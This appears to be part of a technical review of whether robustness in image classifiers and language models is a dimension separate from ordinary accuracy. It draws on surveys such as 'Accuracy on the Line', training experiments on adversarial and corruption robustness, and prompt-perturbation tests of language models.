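To count dimensions, they then fitted a straight line predicting each robustness metric from ImageNet accuracy and ran a principal component analysis on the residuals. For comparison, they shuffled each column of residuals 1,000 times. Only the first component explained significantly more variance than its shuffled counterpart. By this test, the scores support two dimensions, ImageNet accuracy and one other.

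The extra dimension may not be robustness. Developers had tuned these models to do well on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy is an imperfect measure of general capability. Suppose capability has a variance of 1 and this tuning adds a variance of 0.1 to ImageNet accuracy alone. Removing the linear effect of ImageNet accuracy then leaves $0.1/1.1$, or 9%, of the capability variance in every other metric. This leftover part is the same in each metric, so it would produce a shared component even if no model had special robustness. A curved relationship between the accuracies could also produce a shared component, because fitting a straight line would leave errors in many metrics at once.

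Average robustness correlated at 0.73 with average performance on the transfer tasks, but ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer at least as well. When Djolonga and colleagues subtracted ImageNet accuracy from average robustness, the correlation fell to 0.12. With 39 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. Robustness therefore seems to have predicted transfer mostly because the robustness scores reflected ordinary accuracy. Djolonga and colleagues caution that a different set of models might give different results, and they did not study adversarial robustness.

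### Accuracy on the line

The small number of dimensions reflects a regularity that *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documented in more than 3,000 trained models. The paper plots each model's accuracy on the standard test against its accuracy under a shift. Both axes use the probit scale, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Much like the logit, it stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

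On many shifts, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in shifted accuracy that the line explains. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small images in ten classes.

| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later re-collection, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
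| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras only | New camera locations | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

In detailed tests on CIFAR-10.2, changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the images moved its results along the line but not off it. Much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, followed the same line.

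The trend fails most clearly on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a model has to detect tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored between 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new hospital. Researchers have also constructed shifts on which models that are more accurate on the original data tend to be less accurate on the shifted data.

A close linear fit between standard and shifted accuracy limits how many dimensions a table of accuracies can have. If accuracy under each of two shifts rises linearly with standard accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.99, the two shifted accuracies must have a correlation of at least 0.98. A table with fifty such columns would have one dimension and a little noise. If each $R^2$ is 0.44 instead, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.12 to 1, so either shift could add a dimension.

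Like the correlations between language benchmarks, $R^2$ falls when the models are more alike. A line that explains 99% of the variance across a population of models explains only 80% among models with a fifth of the spread in standard accuracy and the same scatter around the line. The best current models may therefore differ in robustness in ways that don't show on a plot that includes very weak ones.

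Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simplified problem with two classes. The images of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$,

$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_1) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. Now let a shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, add a step of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiply the spread by $\gamma$. The same calculation gives

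$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_1) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is the same line for every classifier. For example, if $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, this line alone takes 90% accuracy to about 82%. The second term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. In this problem, robustness is a separate dimension only if the second term varies noticeably between models.

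That can happen if an attacker chooses $\Delta$ after seeing the classifier, or if extra training data contain information about the shift. The line can also break if the shift changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size. When Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction by giving the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, the $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

Checking whether a shift follows the line normally requires labelled images from the new setting. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided this for neural networks by measuring how often two networks give the same answer on ordinary and on shifted images, which needs no labels. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same one. The slopes for accuracy and agreement were 0.95 and 0.97 on ImageNetV2, and matched less closely on CIFAR-10.2, at 0.77 and 0.84. On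 Camelyon17 both fits were poor, with an $R^2$ of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. Agreement between neural networks can therefore give testers an early indication of whether a new shift will add a dimension, but the match did not hold for older methods such as random forests.

### Models above the line

Effective robustness is a model's distance above the line. Taori and colleagues measured it in 2020 for 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had training or design changes meant to improve robustness. On ImageNetV2, nearly all the models were close to the line. The main exceptions were trained on far more images, and the best of them gained only about two points. One model trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Randomly discarding up to 31 of every 32 ImageNet training images lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

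Resistance to artificial disturbances did not carry over to ImageNetV2 either. Among the models outside the standard group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. These correlations probably understate any real link, because the models differed by only a percentage point or two on ImageNetV2, and with 10,000 images, the sampling error of each accuracy is nearly half a point.

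Other natural shifts gave different results. Models trained on attacked images averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points above the line on two tests that count a model's worst answer across neighbouring video frames, though they were still generally less accurate on those frames than comparable ordinary models. One such model was 22.7 points above the line on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The variation that remains after accounting for ordinary accuracy therefore differs between shifts. Djolonga and colleagues included few models trained on attacked images, which may be one reason they found a single residual component.

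In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, a new kind of model, scored far above the line. CLIP learns from images and their captions, and classifies a photograph by matching it to written class names. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) reported that CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. A year later, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* ruled out the number of training images as the cause of CLIP's robustness, because training on a random subset of the images does not change effective robustness.

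Part of CLIP's advantage came from the choice of reference test. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. With ImageNet accuracy as the reference, the YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNetV2. With accuracy on YFCC images as the reference, the ImageNet models did. The authors therefore replaced the line with a plane that uses both accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

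$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\text{logit}\,x + w_y\,\text{logit}\,y + b$$

In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10.2, the apparent advantage of ImageNet models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6, and the gains of CLIP-like models also shrank. The scores still have two dimensions, but the second is accuracy on a different source of photographs, which is easy to mistake for general robustness.

Later work has made this explanation more specific. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on different selections of images. The selection changed effective robustness on sketches and artistic renditions but hardly affected it on natural photographs. The second result is unsurprising because the filter used to select the images did not remove natural ones.

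By 2025, the best models scored close to the ceiling on the older corruption tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that nobody can tell whether such models generalise better or have simply seen the test distortions in training. They built a new set of distortions and tested both models and people on it. The new set was hard for current models, but the best ones matched or beat the best human observers. Scores on the older tests may therefore partly measure what a model saw in training.

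### Nine qualities of 326 models

The broadest current survey is *Beyond Accuracy* by Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They scored 326 ImageNet classifiers on accuracy, calibration error, number of parameters and three kinds of robustness (to attacks, to corruptions and to other domains such as sketches and silhouettes). They measured fairness as class balance, which is how evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They also measured object focus, which is high when changing the background does little harm, and shape bias, the tendency to go by an object's shape when its texture suggests something else.

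More accurate models tended to have better adversarial robustness, robustness to other domains, object focus and shape bias. The link between accuracy and class balance was particularly strong. Apart from calibration and parameter count, most qualities improved together. Calibration error had no significant correlation with most of the others. Its link with accuracy is unclear, because Hesse and colleagues report a significant negative correlation in one place but omit accuracy from their list of significant correlates in another.

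Part of the overlap probably comes from how robustness is scored, which is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy. For example, two models on the line $\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = \text{logit}\,x - 0.6$ with ordinary accuracies of 60% and 85% have accuracies of 45% and 76% under the shift, so their robustness scores are 0.75 and 0.89. The more accurate model scores higher even though both have an effective robustness of zero.

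Adversarial robustness had no significant correlation with robustness to corruptions ($p = 0.84$) or to other domains ($p = 0.15$). With 326 models, these values imply estimated correlations below 0.1, so the lack of significance can't be due to too few models. But these near-zero correlations combine opposite trends. Adversarial robustness correlated negatively with both other kinds of robustness among convolutional networks and positively among Transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another. The negative trend appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection, not in those trained on a version about ten times larger. When Hesse and colleagues limited the analysis to models like those in an earlier study, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.69.

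They also compared groups of similar models that differed in training. Each cell in the table gives the average before and after the change, with the number of models on each side in brackets.

| Change | Accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions | Other domains | Calibration error | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More images, convolutional (14) | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
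| More images, Transformers (16) | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| Adversarial training (11) | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| Training with language (24) | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 | 0.79 → 0.90 |

Training on more images improved most scores together, as expected if they reflected a single general dimension, although Transformers became somewhat less resistant to attacks. Adversarial training and training with language had more selective effects. Models trained with language were as accurate on drawings and silhouettes as on ordinary photographs, but they were no better on corrupted images and worse under attack. Adversarial training more than quadrupled resistance to attacks but had only small, non-significant effects on the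 other two kinds of robustness. These comparisons are good evidence that resistance to attacks and robustness to other domains can vary separately.

It is less certain that language itself causes the gain, because captioned collections contain many sketches and artworks. Hesse and colleagues point out that models trained with language also do better than others trained on similarly large collections, but the two kinds of model still learned from different images. The models trained with language took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on other domains, and the best of them scored 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best model without language.

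Two kinds of robustness can also appear separate because one test is weak. A training recipe called A1 raised the average score under attack from 0.12 to 0.47, while the corruption score fell from 0.50 to 0.06 and accuracy hardly changed. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, the recipe raised the score only from 0.03 to 0.05, while adversarial training raised it from 0.04 to 0.68. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe makes models overfit to the training distribution, which would explain the fall in corruption robustness. But a version trained for a sixth of the time did slightly worse still, so long training can't be the whole explanation.

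### Adversarial accuracy and 106 other benchmarks

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, used AutoAttack to measure 118 models' resistance to attacks and correlated the results with 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library for comparing vision models with biological vision. The neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, the behavioural ones compare its responses with those of people, and the engineering ones measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images.

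The average for each benchmark type predicted adversarial accuracy poorly. The neural average explained at most 13% of the variance, the behavioural average 7% and the engineering average 27%. Correlations for individual benchmarks varied much more. Neural benchmarks tended to correlate positively with adversarial accuracy, behavioural benchmarks often correlated negatively under the stronger attacks, and engineering benchmarks included some of the strongest correlations in both directions. With 118 models, an unrelated benchmark would show a correlation beyond ±0.18 about one time in 20, so the signs of some weaker correlations are probably due to chance.

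Hoak and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by a quarter, a half or all of one brightness step out of 255. Correlations with the behavioural benchmarks mostly fell as the attack grew stronger. One plausible reason is that accuracy under a very weak attack still mostly measures ordinary accuracy, which many behavioural benchmarks also reflect.

Several of the strongest positive correlations came from benchmarks that involve texture, including tests of whether a model classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. This agrees with the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, in which adversarial training raised shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72. The correlation doesn't show that attending to shape protects a model, because adversarial training could raise both scores separately. A few adversarially trained models among the 118 would then be enough to produce the correlation.

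### Models that differ in many ways at once

Developers chose each model's design, size, training images and training method together, usually to reach high accuracy, so these collections of models are not controlled experiments. Most of the convolutional networks that Hesse and colleagues tested were trained on the standard ImageNet dataset, while more of the Transformers were trained on the larger one. Matching models on design removes only some of the differences. In the comparison of training with and without language, the training images and classification method also changed, and the average number of parameters rose from 152 million to 275 million.

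In a separate, more controlled experiment, Djolonga and colleagues trained the same networks with different combinations of dataset size and training length. For the larger network, training on about ten times as many images for ten times as many steps cut errors by 20–30% on most of the shifted tests. Because this change improved nearly everything at once, it could not show which kinds of robustness are separable.

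The mix of models in a survey can determine the sign of a correlation. In the matched comparison above, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 0.08 and raised the score under attack by 0.40. Suppose that the two scores correlate at 0.5 both among ordinary models and among adversarially trained ones, with standard deviations of 0.05 for accuracy and 0.08 for the score under attack. If about 7% of the models (22 in a survey of 326) have had adversarial training, the difference between the groups cancels the trend within them, and the overall correlation is zero. With fewer such models the correlation would be positive, and with more it would be negative, although adversarial training would have the same effect on any one network.

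## Training experiments that change one kind of robustness

Unlike surveys of published models, training experiments change one thing at a time. A researcher trains two copies of a network with the same design, images and schedule except for one change, then runs both through every test. The copies have the same size, budget and developer, so these can't explain a difference in their scores. Two such changes are enough for the two-way test of separability if each affects a different score.

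### Attacks and common perturbations

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, ran this test in both directions. They trained networks to classify photographs as birds, dogs, insects, primates or fish. They measured robustness as accuracy under a disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy.

One network was also trained on images with ten common perturbations, such as blur, rotation and loss of contrast. Its average score on these perturbations was 0.97, compared with 0.85 for the standard network, but it was no better at resisting attacks. Attacks tailored to each network reduced both networks' scores to between 0.00 and 0.08. A small benefit might not show in scores this close to zero, but the network also did no better against weaker attacks designed for another network, where the standard network's scores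 started at 0.68.

In other networks, training on images altered by PGD, an attack that changes an image in many small steps, raised the score under that attack from 0.00 to 0.42 and left the average score for common perturbations at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. But the average stayed the same because large gains on some perturbations offset large losses on others.

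| Perturbation | Standard network | Trained on PGD attacks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | +0.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Electrical interference | 0.81 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
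| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.12 |

So adversarial training does affect robustness to common perturbations, and the gains and losses cancel only because of which perturbations are averaged. Laugros and colleagues kept one noise and one blur, while ImageNet-C, the standard collection of corrupted ImageNet images, has three noises and four blurs. If they had included that many, with the same gain for each, the mean would have risen by about 0.05.

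Other experiments conflict on whether defending against attacks also helps with corruptions, as Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) describe in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported that one defence against attacks also helped with corruptions, but it later turned out not to improve resistance to attacks. Another group found that adversarial training helped with JPEG compression and elastic distortion on 100 ImageNet classes, but Rusak and colleagues found a slight decline on both with the full set of classes.

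In their own comparison, adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, with especially large losses on fog and contrast. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from about 76% to 60.5%. Dividing accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy, as Laugros and colleagues did, gives 0.52 for the standard network and 0.48 for the adversarially trained one. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore comes from the choice of robustness metric.

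The reverse test also gave different results. Rusak and colleagues trained a network on images with Gaussian noise, which raised its accuracy on the other types of corruption from 42.3% to 47.1% and its accuracy under attack from 18.1% to 28.1%. But on a 255-step brightness scale, these attacks changed each pixel by at most a quarter of a step, while those of Laugros and colleagues allowed between about 1 and 13 steps. Training on noise may protect a network against tiny attacks without helping against larger ones.

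### Measuring how far robustness transfers

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned this kind of experiment into a number for any two corruptions, $c_1$ and $c_2$. They train three copies of a network. The standard copy sees only clean images, while $m_1$ also trains on images with $c_1$, and $m_2$ on images with $c_2$. They then test all three copies on clean images and on both kinds of corrupted image. If $R$ is accuracy under a corruption divided by clean accuracy, the overlapping score is

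$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested one. In the 2019 experiments, a standard network scored 0.74 on glass blur. Training on glass blur raised this to 0.98, and training on zoom blur raised it to 0.93, so zoom blur gave $0.19/0.24$, or 79%, of the direct benefit. Training on glass blur gave 78% of the direct benefit on zoom blur, for an overlapping score of 0.78.

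Among the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, those that damage fine texture (noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped significantly. Two network designs gave very similar results. Two other corruptions, a plain border around the image and a plain square over part of it, did not overlap with any of the fifteen.

These results helped to explain how existing robust models behave. Rusak and colleagues trained one such model against learned noise patterns. Its error, as a percentage of AlexNet's, was 21 points lower than a standard network's on the noises, blurs and pixelation, but only 5 points lower on the other ImageNet-C corruptions. Its error was 5 points higher on the border and 8 points higher on the square. A model can thus do much better on a benchmark average while getting worse at something the benchmark leaves out.

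The score replaces negative values with zero, so it can't distinguish corruptions that don't affect each other from corruptions that trade off. It also averages the two directions, so a pair in which each corruption gives half the direct benefit scores the same as a pair in which one gives the full benefit and the other gives none.

In a follow-up, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), the same researchers computed overlapping scores for 40 corruptions and clustered those with similar patterns of overlap. They increased the number of clusters until the mean correlation within clusters passed 0.5, which gave six clusters. Five are easy to name (spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions), and the sixth is a mixture.

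They then measured the accuracy drops of 21 other networks on all 40 corruptions. The average correlation between drops was 0.67 for corruptions in the same cluster and 0.10 for corruptions in different clusters. An experiment on one small network therefore predicted how robustness varies across larger and more varied ones. The number of clusters, six, is less certain because it depends on the threshold and the choice of corruptions.

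### Same training, different weaknesses

Two networks can differ in robustness without anyone intending it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other arbitrary details. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

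In one vision experiment, 50 copies of a ResNet-50 network had an average ImageNet accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With 50,000 test images, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Training on far more data didn't remove this variation. Among 30 networks first trained on 300 million images, the standard deviation was smaller for pixelation (0.8 points) but larger for reduced contrast (1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the ResNet-50s).

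The language case used BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models were about equally accurate, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings. They then tested whether the models relied on gender stereotypes, for example by rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". For each model, they measured how strongly the difference between the two ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others and was only weakly related to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.21).

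In the vision case, too, ordinary accuracy hardly predicted accuracy on corrupted images. This is weaker evidence of separability than it seems, because the ResNet-50s' ordinary accuracies varied little more than they would by chance, which left almost no real differences for the other scores to correlate with.

Correlations between different stress tests don't have this weakness, because models differed substantially on many of the tests. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned another 100 BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and ran them on twelve stress tests. Two versions of the spelling-error test correlated at 0.8, so the scores were reliable enough to show a correlation where one existed. Tests with added negations and tests with added repeated words correlated at 0.4 to 0.5. A test of whether models mistake shared words for shared meaning correlated with the others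 at −0.1 to 0.2.

The published correlations between tests of different weaknesses average about 0.1. If all seven kinds of test correlated at that level, the first principal component would account for only about a quarter of the variance. The correlations are therefore little evidence of a general robustness factor among models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy.

### Reversing the usual correlation

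In most surveys of image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on shifted data rise together. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, made the correlation negative by combining wrong training labels with irrelevant features. They trained more than 400 networks to recognise objects in satellite images, using data in which the region happened to predict the label. They also corrupted each image's label with 50% probability.

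Among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted test. The two accuracies were positively correlated among networks trained with correct labels, and more weakly so among networks that had trained on the wrong labels without fully memorising them.

The reason is that a network can't use relevant features to fit a wrong label. If an airport is labeled "stadium", the network has to rely on details unrelated to airports or stadiums, such as the shade of the surrounding fields. Relying on these details may do little harm on ordinary test images, but it can cause errors when a shift changes them.

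Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and predicts one of two classes from the sign of the total. The shift changes only the irrelevant features. The proof needs three conditions:

- The classifier gives every irrelevant feature it uses a weight of at least $\tau$ and at most $M$, ignoring signs.
- The average shift pushes against those weights, with a strength of at least $\gamma$.
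- The examples are close enough to the boundary between the classes for the combined push to carry them across.

If $k$ is the number of irrelevant features in use, $C$ is the largest distance from the boundary (measured by the classifier's total) and $\sigma$ is the random spread of the shift, then the chance that an example ends up on the wrong side is at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

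If $\tau = M$, $\gamma = 0.5\sigma$ and $C$ is negligible, at least 71% of the examples cross the boundary when 10 irrelevant features are in use, and at least 99% do when 40 are. The push on each feature is small, but the pushes add up, while their random parts partly cancel.

The theorem covers only errors under the shift. A negative correlation also requires that models with better ordinary accuracy use more irrelevant features. In simulations with one relevant feature out of 300 and 20% label noise, larger training sets improved ordinary accuracy but also gave models more wrong labels to memorise, which increased their use of irrelevant features. Few developers would let a model memorise labels as noisy as the satellite labels, so the result is stronger evidence that the usual correlation can fail than that it often fails.

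### Do improvements carry over to other shifts?

The largest of these training studies, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), supports a more general kind of robustness. It compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, using more than 100,000 models. It covered three shifts, separately and in combination. In the first, a misleading feature such as background colour predicts the label during training. In the second, some kinds of image are rare in training, and in the third they are missing.

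Jeon and colleagues conclude that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with the others, even if its designers intended it for only one. Simple image augmentation, such as random cropping or colour changes, did particularly well. On the datasets where the researchers controlled the shifts, four augmentation methods averaged 69.8% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for the basic network. Pretraining the basic network on ImageNet raised its accuracy to 81.5%.

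These averages don't establish a general robustness dimension. Augmentation also improved accuracy when there was no shift, so the gains under shift could come from networks that were better overall. To separate the two explanations, Jeon and colleagues would have had to compare networks with equal ordinary accuracy or use effective robustness.

They don't report how strongly results on different shifts correlate, but this can be calculated from the accuracies they give for 20 trained set-ups on three real-world datasets. For networks trained from scratch, accuracy on wildlife photographs correlates at 0.85 with accuracy on satellite images. Three methods that did very badly on both account for much of this, and without them the correlation is 0.48. Accuracy on tissue images from a new hospital correlates with the other two at only 0.22 and 0.15. The pattern is similar for networks first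 trained on ImageNet, with correlations of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.24. With only 20 set-ups these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that improvements carry over between some shifts much more than between others. Earlier surveys also found accuracy under shift hardest to predict on the tissue images.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, found that none of the popular candidate causes of robustness they tested predicted performance on all kinds of test. They compared 48 networks that had the same ResNet-50 design but different training, and measured shape bias (and so its opposite, texture bias), reliance on coarse or fine detail, and the band of detail in which added noise disrupts recognition. If one of these were the single cause of robustness, it should have predicted robustness on every test.

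Shape bias correlated strongly and negatively with accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks best when they relied about equally on shape and texture. Reliance on fine detail correlated positively with most kinds of generalisation but negatively with resistance to attacks. Many of the relationships differed between adversarially trained networks and other networks.

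Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was a better predictor than most of these measurements. It had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the average of the other benchmarks, excluding attacks and a set of artificially stylised images, which did not correlate with it. So even with the design held fixed, models that did better on ImageNet strongly tended to do better across those benchmarks on average, but not to resist attacks better.

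### Reasoning and instruction following in language models

In Hardy and colleagues' leaderboard analysis, instruction following was the strongest candidate for a dimension separate from general ability. Several training experiments from 2025 tested whether it is also separate from reasoning. One of them, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, trained Qwen-2.5 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Some models learned by imitating worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and others received a reward when their own answers were correct (reinforcement learning). Both methods improved reasoning, but neither improved instruction following, and the paper concludes that such training weakens it.

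Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to follow instructions, with a reward based on the models' own internal signals. Instruction following improved significantly while reasoning performance held steady, which shows that the trade-off between them isn't inevitable. This experiment and the previous one come close to the two-way test for separable properties, although they used different training set-ups.

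Whether mathematics looks like part of a general ability or a separate skill can depend on how a model is trained on it. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base that were trained only on mathematics questions. The version trained with reinforcement learning improved on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that don't involve reasoning. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning improved somewhat on other reasoning tasks but much less on non-reasoning tasks, and models trained this way often lost general abilities.

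Capability training can also make a model more robust to altered prompts. In *Beyond Accuracy: Dissecting Mathematical Reasoning for LLMs Under Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) gave models step-by-step plans for solving problems. Surprisingly, the plans lowered accuracy on the hardest benchmarks, but much less for models trained with reinforcement learning than for the base models they came from.

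### Why experiments and surveys can both be right

Surveys of published classifiers tend to find one or two large dimensions, while training experiments keep finding properties that change separately. This is again partly because the surveyed models vary widely in ability. Suppose that accuracy on pixelated images has a standard deviation of 15 points across a varied collection of models. The 2.4-point variation that D'Amour and colleagues got from random seeds would make up $(2.4/15)^2$, or less than 3%, of that variance. Ordinary accuracy could still explain 97% of the variance in the survey, even though it explains almost none of the differences between networks trained the same way.

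The number of dimensions a survey finds also depends on which models it includes. Djolonga and colleagues found only one component beyond ImageNet accuracy in their survey, while Laugros and colleagues found six groups of corruptions that also appeared in a survey of 21 networks. But 15 of those 21 had special training or design changes, many meant to improve robustness. Dimensions that don't show up among ordinary models can become large when a survey includes models whose developers tried to change one property at a time.

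A survey covers only the models people chose to build, so an experiment can reveal variation that the survey missed. For example, testers who rely only on a survey might drop a contrast test because its results duplicated those of other tests across a hundred ordinary models. If a developer then adopted adversarial training, the testers might miss the damage to contrast robustness.

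## Perturbation and repeat-run tests of language models and agents

Testers can measure a language model's robustness without training anything, by rewording a prompt, corrupting part of it or running the same task again. Researchers disagree about whether the results add much information beyond accuracy. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness follows from performance, so a model that has mastered a task will do well however the prompt looks. They conclude that researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness, because it will improve along with accuracy.

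Rabanser and colleagues argue the opposite, that testers have to measure reliability separately because a capable agent can still be unreliable. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) agree in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, on the grounds that reliability is a property of a whole system under stated conditions. A changed tool format or an outdated manual can make a capable model fail, and evidence from one configuration may not hold for the next. Their argument comes from engineering practice, so it doesn't establish how closely measured reliability and accuracy correlate.

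### Twenty-four versions of each question

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB (judging whether a film review is positive), and the hardest was GPQA. The others were BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), MMLU, MMLU-Pro and RewardBench (choosing the better of two answers).

The models answered each question under 24 configurations. These combined two paraphrases, two different numbers of worked examples, two temperatures (the setting that controls randomness) and three noise conditions. One noise condition added a random string at each end of the prompt, and another replaced the spaces with a different character. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers were the same, whether right or wrong.

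Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.05. On IMDB, where every model was 95% to 97% accurate, the models gave the same answer all 24 times for 81% to 94% of the questions.

For comparison, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how often 24 answers would all agree if each had an independent chance of being right. On IMDB this baseline was only 33% to 54%. A model can easily exceed it, because the baseline assumes that all questions are equally hard for the model. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of a set of yes/no questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 95% and it is consistent on about 90% of the questions, while the baseline is $0.95^{24}$, or 29%. Accuracy and consistency are close in this example because both depend mostly on how many answers the model knows.

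The 92.4% figure mainly reflects that models are less consistent on harder datasets. Average accuracy fell from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, and about 87% of the variance in the published accuracies lies between datasets. Whether robustness is a separate dimension depends on how models differ on the same dataset. If the fitted line had the same slope within each dataset and all the scatter around it came from differences between models, accuracy would explain only about 60% of the variance in robustness among models on the same dataset.

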